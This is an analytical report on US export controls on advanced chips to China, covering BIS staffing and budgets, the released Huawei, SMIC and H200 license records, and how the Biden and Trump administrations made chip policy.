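Some people move from BIS to the exporters' side. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims published Mi-Yong Kim's defense of the Operating Committee in the same year that Kim stopped chairing the committee. Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025) reports that most of the bureau's senior leaders were forced into "early retirement" in early 2025. Their departure probably gave law firms more former officials to hire. Some exporters evidently value such people, since they told CSIS that they had chosen firms for their BIS connections.

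None of this shows that officials approve licenses to please a future employer. The House review criticizes BIS harshly in almost every other respect but contains no such accusation. Not all former officials side with exporters. Nikakhtar, for example, recommended a presumption of denial for all exports to China of items controlled on national security grounds. A test would need to check whether officials were more lenient with companies that later hired them or their law firms, and outsiders can't do this because most license files are confidential.

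### Would another department do better?

The State Department already licenses weapons exports, but diplomats have their own reasons to approve a sale, such as keeping an ally happy. The inspector general's 1999 report also recorded concerns about State's ability to review the export cases it already had.

Treasury's sanctions office is a more useful comparison. When it sanctions a company, the restrictions automatically cover any firm that the company owns at least half of. BIS has usually listed affiliates one by one. After BIS listed SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells AI surveillance equipment, the company's lawyer concluded that only its Beijing branch was restricted, and SenseTime told investors that the listing had done it no material harm. The House committee urged BIS to copy Treasury's rule. BIS later adopted a version of it, the affiliates rule, and then suspended it. BIS did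 both while part of Commerce, so moving the bureau was not necessary to get the rule and might not have prevented its suspension. Treasury's task is also different, because sanctions officials mostly need to know who owns a company, while chip licensing officials must also assess the product.

Since the 1980s, officials and legislators have proposed putting several different agencies in charge of export controls. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted to merge the separate systems for weapons and dual-use goods. A merger would have addressed exporters' common complaint that they couldn't tell whether to apply to State or Commerce, but the two departments still run separate systems. McCaul promised in 2022 to study moving export controls to another agency, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes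 tougher China dual-use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023) reported that by January 2023 congressional staff were considering moving them to the Pentagon.

The Defense Department would probably refuse more licenses. It would also have less reason to care about the economic costs that ECRA requires officials to consider, so moving export controls there could replace one bias with another. An independent agency would be free of the commerce secretary's control but still subject to the president's. BIS was part of Commerce both when it imposed the chip controls of October 2022 and when it relaxed the H200 policy in January 2026, under a different president.

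The House committee did not recommend moving BIS. It proposed majority voting instead, which, based on figures for 2017 to 2019, would have changed about 20 of the roughly 350 decisions that reached the interagency committee each year. The effect could be larger now, since departments might object more often if they expected to win.

### Is the problem money?

BIS officials have long argued that they have too much to do. Matt Borman, then a senior licensing official, said the staff spent 100 percent of their time on Russia, another 100 percent on China and another 100 percent on everything else. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (GAO, Kessler and Torres, 2026) shows that the bureau's budget has grown considerably.

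| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | 171 |
| 2024 | About $190 million | 247 |
| 2026 | $235 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | 669 |

The increase from 2013 to 2024 was 104 percent, or 52 percent after inflation. Total funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains from foreign threats. The licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although BIS processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013.

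The 2027 request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler told the House committee that enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more leads than they could handle. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick told appropriators new agents would pay for themselves in fines. It is hard to say whether 669 enforcement positions is the right number. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not produced a bureau-wide one since 2016. When auditors asked for the model behind a 2024 staffing estimate, BIS didn't provide it.

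A staff shortage plausibly explains slow investigations and weak research on Chinese buyers. One former official told the House committee's staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. But the committee also accused BIS of failing to make such hiring a priority, and a lack of money doesn't explain how BIS used the staff it had. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, who credits the administration's tougher approach. That comparison makes the administration look better than it should, because 2024 was a low year and the Seagate penalty alone was $300 million in 2023. Still, the figures suggest that penalty totals depend heavily on a few big cases and on what officials are willing to pursue.

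In China, more US officers would help only if Beijing let them work, because a 2004 agreement restricts their number and each inspection needs Chinese consent. From 2016 to 2021, US officers there checked an average of 55 buyers a year, against about 4,000 active licenses.

Lack of staff is an even poorer explanation for decisions such as dropping the controls on chipmaking tools in 2015. A conflict of missions could explain that decision, but it doesn't fit the licensing delays of 2025 and 2026, which hurt exporters. BIS had worked much faster in fiscal 2023, with about the same number of licensing positions as a decade earlier. Several unnamed people told Transport Topics that Kessler had since insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, whereas previous under secretaries rarely got involved in individual applications. Kessler says officials used to rubber-stamp licenses,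 which would be a reason for closer review. But the bureau handles more than a hundred licenses a day, and hiring more licensing officers won't help much if they all have to wait for Kessler.

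## What do released license records show about approvals for Chinese customers?

Outsiders rarely see which sales Kessler and other officials approve, because ECRA makes license applications and decisions confidential. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee has published several sets of records on Chinese customers since 2021. BIS approved tens of billions of dollars of sales to blacklisted companies in 2020 and 2021, and almost 900,000 AI chips for China in 2025 and 2026. It is much less clear how much of this the customers received.

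### How a confidential license becomes public

The confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* forbids BIS to publish license files unless the commerce secretary finds that publication is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee that oversees export controls can request any file, but neither can publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The minority party therefore needs votes from the majority to publish confidential records that it can obtain on its own.

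In November 2020, Representative McCaul, then the senior Republican on the Democratic-led committee, asked BIS for data on every Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS replied the following May with data on only two of them, according to a log of requests that McCaul later sent to the administration (McCaul, 2023, *BIS Oversight Request Renewal*). In October 2021, the committee voted to publish those data.

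In August 2025, Congress required BIS to report each year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on who applied to sell what to certain buyers, and what BIS decided. The first report was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The committees could already request all of this information, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out. The requirement, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, covers buyers on the Entity List or Commerce's list of military end users. It doesn't cover buyers that are only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, a list that became controversial in 2026.

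### The Huawei and SMIC licenses

The two companies in the 2021 release were Huawei, on the Entity List since May 2019, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, which joined it in December 2020. The data run from November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives these totals:

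| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |
| Not accounted for | 6 | 0 |

BIS approved 91 percent of the SMIC applications. It approved 69 percent of the Huawei applications it had finished processing, or 67 percent of all those it had received.

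McCaul often pointed out that BIS had denied fewer than 1 percent of the applications (3 of 375). That figure excludes the 65 applications, worth about $31 billion, that BIS returned. Foley Hoag suggests that some applicants had left out information and others may have asked for their applications back when they met opposition. Some of the 65 returns probably amounted to denials.

Even so, these are high approval rates for companies that were supposed to face a presumption of denial. At least for SMIC, much of the explanation is that the strict policy applied to very little. BIS had limited its restrictions to tools "uniquely capable" of making advanced chips, meaning those of 10 nanometers and below, so a machine that could also make older chips was not covered. McCaul had warned that this wording might restrict almost nothing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to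 Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024). Huawei's suppliers could also sell less sensitive products. They received licenses for chips used in car video screens and sensors, according to a Reuters report cited in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*.

Most of the licenses were for goods that would not normally have needed one. Freifeld and Alper (2021), in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, report that 80 of the 113 Huawei licenses and 121 of the 188 SMIC licenses covered non-sensitive items that were restricted only because of the buyer. The other 100 licenses, a third of the total, covered more sensitive items. Non-sensitive items could still matter to the chip industry, since BIS told the committee that nearly half of the items in the least restricted categories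 were semiconductors.

### What the critics and Commerce made of the figures

Republicans took the release as proof that the blacklist was failing. Senator Marco Rubio said President Biden needed to explain why the companies kept getting "waivers." But Trump was still president for more than two of the five months in the data, and Commerce said it had processed the applications under policies that the Trump administration wrote and Biden kept. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, McCaul connected the licenses to reports that week of a Chinese hypersonic weapon test and said American technology had probably supported the program. It may have, but the license totals aren't enough to establish that.

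Commerce objected that the committee had published an "arbitrary snapshot." It also said that exporters use only about half of their licenses, so an approval does not necessarily lead to a shipment. A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration, whom Freifeld and Alper do not name, agreed and said that the policy had kept leading-edge technology from the two companies without needless harm to other exports. This official was presumably defending a policy that colleagues had written, so the agreement across parties is weaker support for Commerce than it appears.

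On the difference between licenses and shipments, though, Commerce was clearly right. McCaul said in 2023 that $60 billion "went into Huawei" and $40 billion to SMIC, as ExecutiveGov reported. By the House committee's own figures, American exports to China came to roughly $150 billion in 2021. If McCaul were right, licenses issued in less than six months would have delivered the equivalent of two-thirds of a year's exports to just two companies. It is much more likely that suppliers asked for generous amounts because a license is generally good for four years. (Some licenses also cover goods made outside the United States, which don't count as American exports.)

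The two totals may also overlap. The single SMIC denial was for $57,408,000, and the two Huawei denials together came to $57,408,002. The simplest explanation is that one application named both companies and BIS counted it twice, and that the other Huawei denial was listed at $2. BIS said that in many cases neither Huawei nor SMIC was the final user. If it counted some approvals twice as well, the combined figure of $103 billion is too high.

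None of these corrections satisfied Congress. A later release, which Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported, covered every Chinese company on the Entity List for the first three months of 2022. BIS had approved $23 billion of licenses and denied 8 percent, according to the committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*. The higher denial rate doesn't show that BIS had become stricter, because the data covered many more companies.

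By then, critics wanted tighter licensing as well as publication of the records. In September 2023, Republican legislators asked BIS to adopt a policy of denial for all sales to Huawei, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Republicans Demand Tougher Export Controls, Criminal Charges for Huawei, SMIC* (2023). In July 2024, the House Appropriations Committee urged BIS to revoke all existing licenses for sales to Huawei and SMIC. The committee was particularly concerned that Huawei could still buy American chips for consumer devices, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC* (2024).

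### The H200 records of November 2026

The next major release concerned AI chips themselves. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to Chinese companies. Committee members voted on the release that day, as the law requires, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) presents the release as the chairman's own act.

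By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press story *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists many of the buyers. The ride-hailing company DiDi, the video app Kuaishou and Alibaba could each buy 75,000 chips, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

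TrendForce reported that BIS had capped purchases at 75,000 chips per customer. Yet Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each got approval for 150,000. In both cases, one company could buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a subsidiary could buy another 75,000 from AMD. So the cap apparently applied to each legal entity, or to each chipmaker's sales to a customer, rather than to the corporate group's total purchases.

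### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who had testified in favor of strict controls, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. He also questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. The percentage is right for approvals, but McGuire, like McCaul before him, described approved chips as delivered.

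Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, but it does not identify them. In those cases, BIS had no designation to consider. But the Defense Department both compiles the list and reviews license applications, so its officials may already have had evidence against companies they were about to add. BIS told CNBC that its decisions involve several agencies. That doesn't show whether the Defense Department supported these sales, accepted them reluctantly, or opposed them and was overruled.

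Committee Chairman Brian Mast raised a separate concern about middlemen. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had found that the firms had empty offices and ties to companies under US sanctions. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales through them, but he did not claim to know that it had. The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Exporters have an interest in rating the risk low, so reviewers should not give those ratings much weight.

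BIS replied that it had followed the January 2026 rule and had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that BIS had imposed strict conditions and limited volumes. The release did not immediately change the policy on direct sales. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

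### Approved, but how many delivered?

The records list the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped," but that status dates from May, six months before the committee published the records. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few." Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had licenses.

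The sales still appear to have been substantial. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or about 11 percent of the number approved for both chipmakers. The true number could be quite different because the revenue may include other products and covers only one quarter.

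Besides an American license, a sale requires a Chinese buyer who wants the chips on the terms offered and Beijing's permission to import them. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. If so, the low number of deliveries is weak evidence of how strict BIS was.

### Did BIS approve one chip in four?

BIS approved about 26 percent of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not "approving everything they got willy nilly." The percentage is weak evidence of that, because it depends on how many chips the companies requested. Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's automated news report *House panel releases records* (2026). If Nvidia had requested only the 75,000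 that BIS allowed, the overall share would have been about 29 percent, with no change in what Tencent could buy.

The share of applications approved could be far higher. The Associated Press describes the 3.4 million as the amount requested across the 21 applications that BIS approved. On that reading, BIS approved all 21 but reduced the quantities, which suggests a lenient agency that sets caps. J News Network describes it as the amount requested in the whole period. Some of the unapproved chips may then belong to applications that BIS denied, returned or had not yet decided, so the agency could be turning many buyers away.

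Approval rates by value are also imperfect, because one very large application can change them considerably and exporters supply the value estimates. For SMIC, BIS approved 91 percent of applications but 97 percent of their dollar value, because the applications it returned or denied were smaller on average. For Huawei, the approved share by value was 67 percent, slightly below the approved share of finished applications.

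These percentages also leave out sales for which companies never sought a license. Foley Hoag thought that Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers had probably applied only for items they expected BIS to allow. A strict policy can therefore produce a high approval rate by discouraging hopeless applications, and a looser policy can produce a lower rate by attracting more ambitious ones. The difference between 91 percent for SMIC and 26 percent for the H200 therefore doesn't show that BIS became tougher.

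The computing power a license would let a buyer have is a more informative measure. A single customer's allowance of 75,000 chips was more than 130 times the roughly 570 chips at which the November 2026 rule starts to restrict data centers that supply Chinese companies.

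## How did the Biden White House build the chip controls?

The limits that BIS relaxed for the H200 date from the Biden administration. A small group on the NSC staff designed them under National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, and the Commerce Department turned them into regulations. Sullivan and several others have publicly explained the policy, but almost everything known about their disputes with Commerce comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is in The Wire China, an online news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025.

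### Researchers who joined the government

Much of the idea for the chip controls came from two organizations. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny then led. They helped write reports there urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report.

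McGuire told The Wire China that they saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the first Trump administration had shown it could be used legally. In 2020 that administration had applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The rule extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government could stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling chips to a Chinese company.

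All five researchers had joined the Biden administration by 2021, working on the NSC staff and in the White House science office. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the policy and got the departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the group stretched the existing law as far as possible.

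During the presidential transition, the group already had instructions to start on chipmaking equipment, and it later extended the plan to AI chips. Former officials recall that Biden wanted the controls to be narrow and told them to "use a scalpel." Four people said his instruction on technological competition with China more broadly was "Go for the jugular." Sullivan's formula was a "small yard" with a "high fence," meaning strict protection for a few technologies.

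That formula doesn't specify how big the yard should be, and the yard grew. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the original aim was to deny a competitor an input to military and intelligence power while leaving alone products such as gaming chips. Large language models then changed officials' view of what belonged inside the yard. The first rule came out in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, so some of the later tightening was a response to new technology rather than a correction of earlier mistakes.

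The group's main counterparts at Commerce were Secretary Gina Raimondo, BIS head Alan Estevez, and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration. Estevez took over BIS, which issued the controls, in April 2022. According to The Wire China, Biden had signed off on the controls by early that year, so Estevez probably inherited the decision.

Estevez, who had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, willingly carried on the approach he inherited. In the Center for a New American Security transcript *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said that BIS does "not balance trade with national security" and that he didn't coordinate his plans with his trade counterpart at Commerce. The disputes with the White House that later leaked mostly concerned Raimondo or "Commerce" in general.

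### Two letters and a speech

In mid-2022 Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, then its most powerful chip. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands about equipment were going slowly, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s. On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. A former official told The Wire China that the episode created an "enabling environment" for the controls, although they were not a direct response to it.

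BIS sent its "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD that month, so the companies had no draft to lobby against. But the letters revealed part of the policy before anyone had explained it. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes confusion and weeks of criticism before the full rule appeared.

Sullivan explained much of the reasoning on September 16. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale," trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). A sliding scale lets China buy better chips as American chips improve, while a fixed limit leaves the permitted chips further behind every year. Asked in October whether the limit would move as chips advanced, Estevez confirmed that BIS meant to keep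 it fixed, saying he expected "to be standing on that floor."

Sullivan also said in the speech that export controls on Russia had hurt an adversary as well as kept technology from it. Those controls drew partly on the plan for China. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

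Three weeks before the most important rule came out, Sullivan promised companies "an opportunity to provide input at the right time." On September 30, Chhabra said at a public Brookings event (*Global China*, 2022, transcript) that companies often told officials they would simply prefer red lines.

### Going first

At the same event, Chhabra warned against restricting a technology if a foreign company would take over the sales. He said this was why the United States needed allies to join its controls. A week later, on October 7, the administration restricted chipmaking equipment without an agreement with Japan or the Netherlands.

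At CNAS, Estevez defended the rule on two grounds. It covered about 11 tools that only American companies made, so no foreign competitor could yet supply replacements. Allies had also been asking the United States to show that it had "skin in the game," so he called the rule a "down payment" on a joint policy. He said the October timing "just worked out" because the rule was ready. That sounds less urgent than the race against the H100 that The Wire China described, but the August letters had already covered that chip.

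Neither Estevez nor The Wire China's sources describe Commerce as opposing the decision to go first. Within four months, the two allies agreed to follow, though with looser controls. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws.

Accounts differ on how companies reacted. Estevez said that many had already been subject to similar restrictions, that the rule wasn't a complete shock, and that no company had told him it would be ruined. The Wire China reports that the controls caught Nvidia off guard and that alarmed companies and allies flooded the White House with calls. According to two people, Sullivan personally spoke to many companies' leaders. They took their complaints to him even though Commerce had issued the rule, which suggests that they held the White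 House responsible for it.

Estevez conceded that one provision had surprised people. It barred "U.S. persons," including green card holders, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that firms had to suspend some of their work there immediately. Three weeks later BIS was still preparing guidance on which jobs the ban covered, so companies had to decide for themselves in the meantime. Estevez said he hadn't been trying to go after "the billing clerk."

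### The 2023 revision

A more serious flaw in the 2022 rule was that it restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips were above certain limits. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains, Nvidia could therefore avoid the restrictions by slowing only the links, as it did in the A800 and H800.

In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, from January 2025, Estevez described spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with Raimondo and Sullivan, discussing the details of a parameter in one of the rules. He remembered thinking, "Shouldn't Jake be doing something else?" This is good evidence of White House control because it comes from a named Commerce official and shows the national security adviser working on a detail that a licensing engineer might normally settle. Estevez also admitted that "we didn't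 get the parameter exactly right" and said that almost nobody on his team had ever made a chip. They learned more from engineers Commerce had hired to run its chip subsidy program, and from talking to chipmakers and AI developers.

News of the revision was public months before BIS issued the rule in October 2023. In June, Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) reported that the administration was considering broader restrictions. In July, the chairman and the top Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) wrote to Raimondo to ask for them.

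Four former officials told The Wire China that the departments had spent months debating how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell. According to one person, Commerce under Raimondo proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and the other three departments rejected the idea. By the same account, Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening, including extending the controls to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. Raimondo didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The debate is fairly well supported, but the claim about Commerce's proposal comes from a single unnamed source.

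The final rule dropped the test based on link speed and relied on total processing performance, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Raimondo defended it publicly. "We cannot let China get these chips," she said that December, while asking for more money to enforce the controls (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). She also warned chipmakers that if they redesigned chips to get around the limit, she would control the new ones "the very next day." A year later, she called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand." Estevez explained in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, that she believed the controls would work only for a limited time. Her public statements do not rule out the anonymous account, since a secretary who loses an internal argument is still expected to defend the result.

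Diplomacy with Beijing may have delayed the 2023 rule, but BIS still published it a month before Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in California. Estevez says that before every major control, officials went through a checklist that included enforceability, the effect on industry and China's likely retaliation. The Wire China's account of the threshold dispute doesn't mention Treasury arguing for restraint to protect relations with Beijing, although the department might have been expected to. Commerce attracted more suspicion. After Bloomberg reported that Raimondo might agree to a working group with Beijing on export controls, three senior Republicans wrote to her about it (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2023).

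### The package of December 2024

By 2024 Chinese factories were making fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing each fine pattern in several passes. This method wastes many chips, but Estevez pointed out that a subsidized factory can afford the waste. On December 2, BIS responded by restricting high-bandwidth memory and about two dozen more kinds of tools, and by adding names to the Entity List.

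The package came out months late because the administration was negotiating with allies and trying to address industry's concerns. Stars and Stripes (2024) describes a dispute much like the one in 2023. Two US officials said that toolmakers had lobbied for looser restrictions on factories linked to Huawei and had found Commerce receptive, but that the White House, State, Defense and Energy rejected the change. A third official said that lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus," which leaves open whether Commerce wanted a softer rule. The account doesn't mention Treasury either.

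Other changes did weaken the package. According to officials and analysts, the administration had considered listing more factories before allies and companies objected. The final list left out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), one of China's largest memory chipmakers. CXMT was trying to develop memory for AI chips, which could replace the high-bandwidth memory that the administration was cutting off. The list also omitted several factories that SMIC had built since its own listing in 2020.

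These omissions undercut one of the package's strictest provisions. For certain listed factories, BIS claimed control over foreign-made equipment that contained even one chip designed or made with American technology. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, asked why the government would write such a strict rule and then exempt so many factories. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* gave the new rules a C+ and criticized them for a harmful delay and too many concessions to industry.

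Estevez considered an affiliates rule like the one BIS adopted and then suspended in 2025. He decided against it because some affiliates were harmless and he wanted BIS to investigate and choose "which parts of the tree were rotten." That approach is more flexible, but when officials must choose each factory by name, companies and foreign governments can argue about each one.

### The last week

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered chips and some closed "model weights," the numbers that make up a trained AI system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

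Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents the rule as an attempt to decide how widely the United States should share its AI technology. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on it, told The Wire China that selling more chips abroad raises the odds that some will reach China, but selling fewer may leave a market for Chinese companies to fill. Sullivan has since said he wanted other countries to use American chips, with good security, but wanted most of the computing power for American AI to stay in the United States.

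The plan seems to have changed form late. In December, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) relayed a report that an executive order might cap chip sales around the world. The administration instead issued a Commerce regulation that, by Estevez's account, let buyers acquire up to about 1,700 chips without a license. According to Defense One (2025), companies got 120 days to comment, which Raimondo called "extraordinary," and a year to meet the new standards. Cloud companies still objected, and Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. Even Estevez later said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in the rule, although he supported the general method.

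The day after the announcement, an audience member at CSIS asked Estevez why BIS was in such a hurry. He replied that much of the work was ready, that a new team could lose months learning the process, and that most of the rules had support in both parties. BIS was about to issue another rule that week to increase scrutiny of chip factories. The rule followed reports in October that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei.

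Estevez's argument was reasonable for that rule, but it didn't work for the diffusion rule. On May 13, two days before the comment period was due to end, BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. To make a worldwide licensing system last, an administration probably needed to publish it early enough for some of it to become routine before the election.

### Coherent, or just late?

Former Biden officials tend to say that they made China policy more coherent. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 of them, reports that they set out to make the policy coherent and disciplined and treated technology as its center. The study warns that such interviews may contain some self-aggrandizement.

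The better evidence for coherence comes from anonymous accounts of what happened when Commerce disagreed. Raimondo's reported 2023 proposal would have let Nvidia keep selling a chip about as good as the A800, and the limit Estevez had promised to hold would have lasted less than a year. The White House and three departments rejected the proposal, according to the same single source, and two officials said the White House and those departments also rejected a looser rule in 2024.

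The case against the White House rests on what Chinese companies could buy in the meantime.

| Gap | How long it lasted | What China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| The link-speed test in the 2022 rule | About a year | A800 and H800 chips |
| The wait for the December 2024 package | Several months | Tools and components that the package later restricted |
| The performance limit in the 2023 rule | Until April 2025 | H20 chips |

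Allen told Stars and Stripes that the first gap gave Chinese companies a year to stockpile billions of dollars' worth of chips almost as good as the banned ones. DeepSeek's H800s were among the chips that the gap let through. Nvidia's revenue from China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, although China's share of the company's sales fell from 21 to 13 percent. Those figures include products other than AI chips, so they don't measure the stockpile, but they suggest that the first rule didn't cut China off.

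The evidence that China used the 2024 delay to stockpile equipment is weaker. An unnamed analyst said it did, but direct American equipment exports to China that year were well below their 2021 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of any large stockpile probably came through other countries or from foreign suppliers.

These gaps are harder to blame on central control. The link-speed mistake was technical, and wider consultation might have caught it. But consultation would also have warned Chinese buyers, and Nvidia had little reason to point out a loophole it could use. The 2023 revision took months partly because Commerce and the other departments disagreed, so a White House with more control might have closed the gap sooner. The 2024 package waited mainly for allies and industry. Kendler's explanation is that officials "did the best [they] could with the information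 [they] had," and that the information kept changing.

That explanation doesn't explain the H20 well. By the end of 2023, officials knew that Nvidia would design chips to fit just under a new limit, and Raimondo had publicly promised to respond within a day. The administration had another 13 months in office but never restricted the chip. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would have restricted it eventually.

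## Who has decided chip policy in the second Trump administration?

The Trump administration restricted the H20 within three months of taking office and lifted the restriction three months later. More reversals followed, because President Trump settled the biggest questions personally, often while negotiating with Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had considerable control over how and how fast the government carried out these decisions. The NSC staff, which had led chip policy under Biden, appears to have mattered much less.

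### New people in old jobs

David Feith was senior director for technology and national security on Trump's NSC staff, the post Tarun Chhabra had held under Biden. In April 2025 the White House fired Feith and at least two other senior NSC officials. Some of the firings followed a meeting at which the far-right activist Laura Loomer urged Trump to dismiss NSC staff. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, also attended, according to Fortune (2025). Loomer gave Trump a list of people she considered disloyal, but some dismissals came before the meeting, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge* (2025). Trump played down Loomer's role and would not explain the firings, according to Michigan Public's *Trump downplays the role of far-right activist in firings of NSC staff* (2025). Because the reported complaint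 was about loyalty rather than chips, the firings are poor evidence that Trump had already decided to loosen the controls.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio later replaced Waltz as national security adviser, and the White House cut the NSC staff. Rubio still held both posts in November 2026, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). He therefore has to settle disputes among the departments while running one of them. The November 2026 chip rule lets the commerce secretary consult either the secretary of state or the national security adviser before adding countries, which for now means consulting Rubio in either case.

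Trump also created the post of White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and in December 2024 he picked the venture capitalist David Sacks to fill it, according to *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). Sacks was a part-time "special government employee," limited to 130 days of service. He left in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of outside science and technology advisers, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* reported (Mitchell, 2026). He held the post during all the main chip decisions of 2025 but left it months before the cabinet quarreled over Megaspeed.

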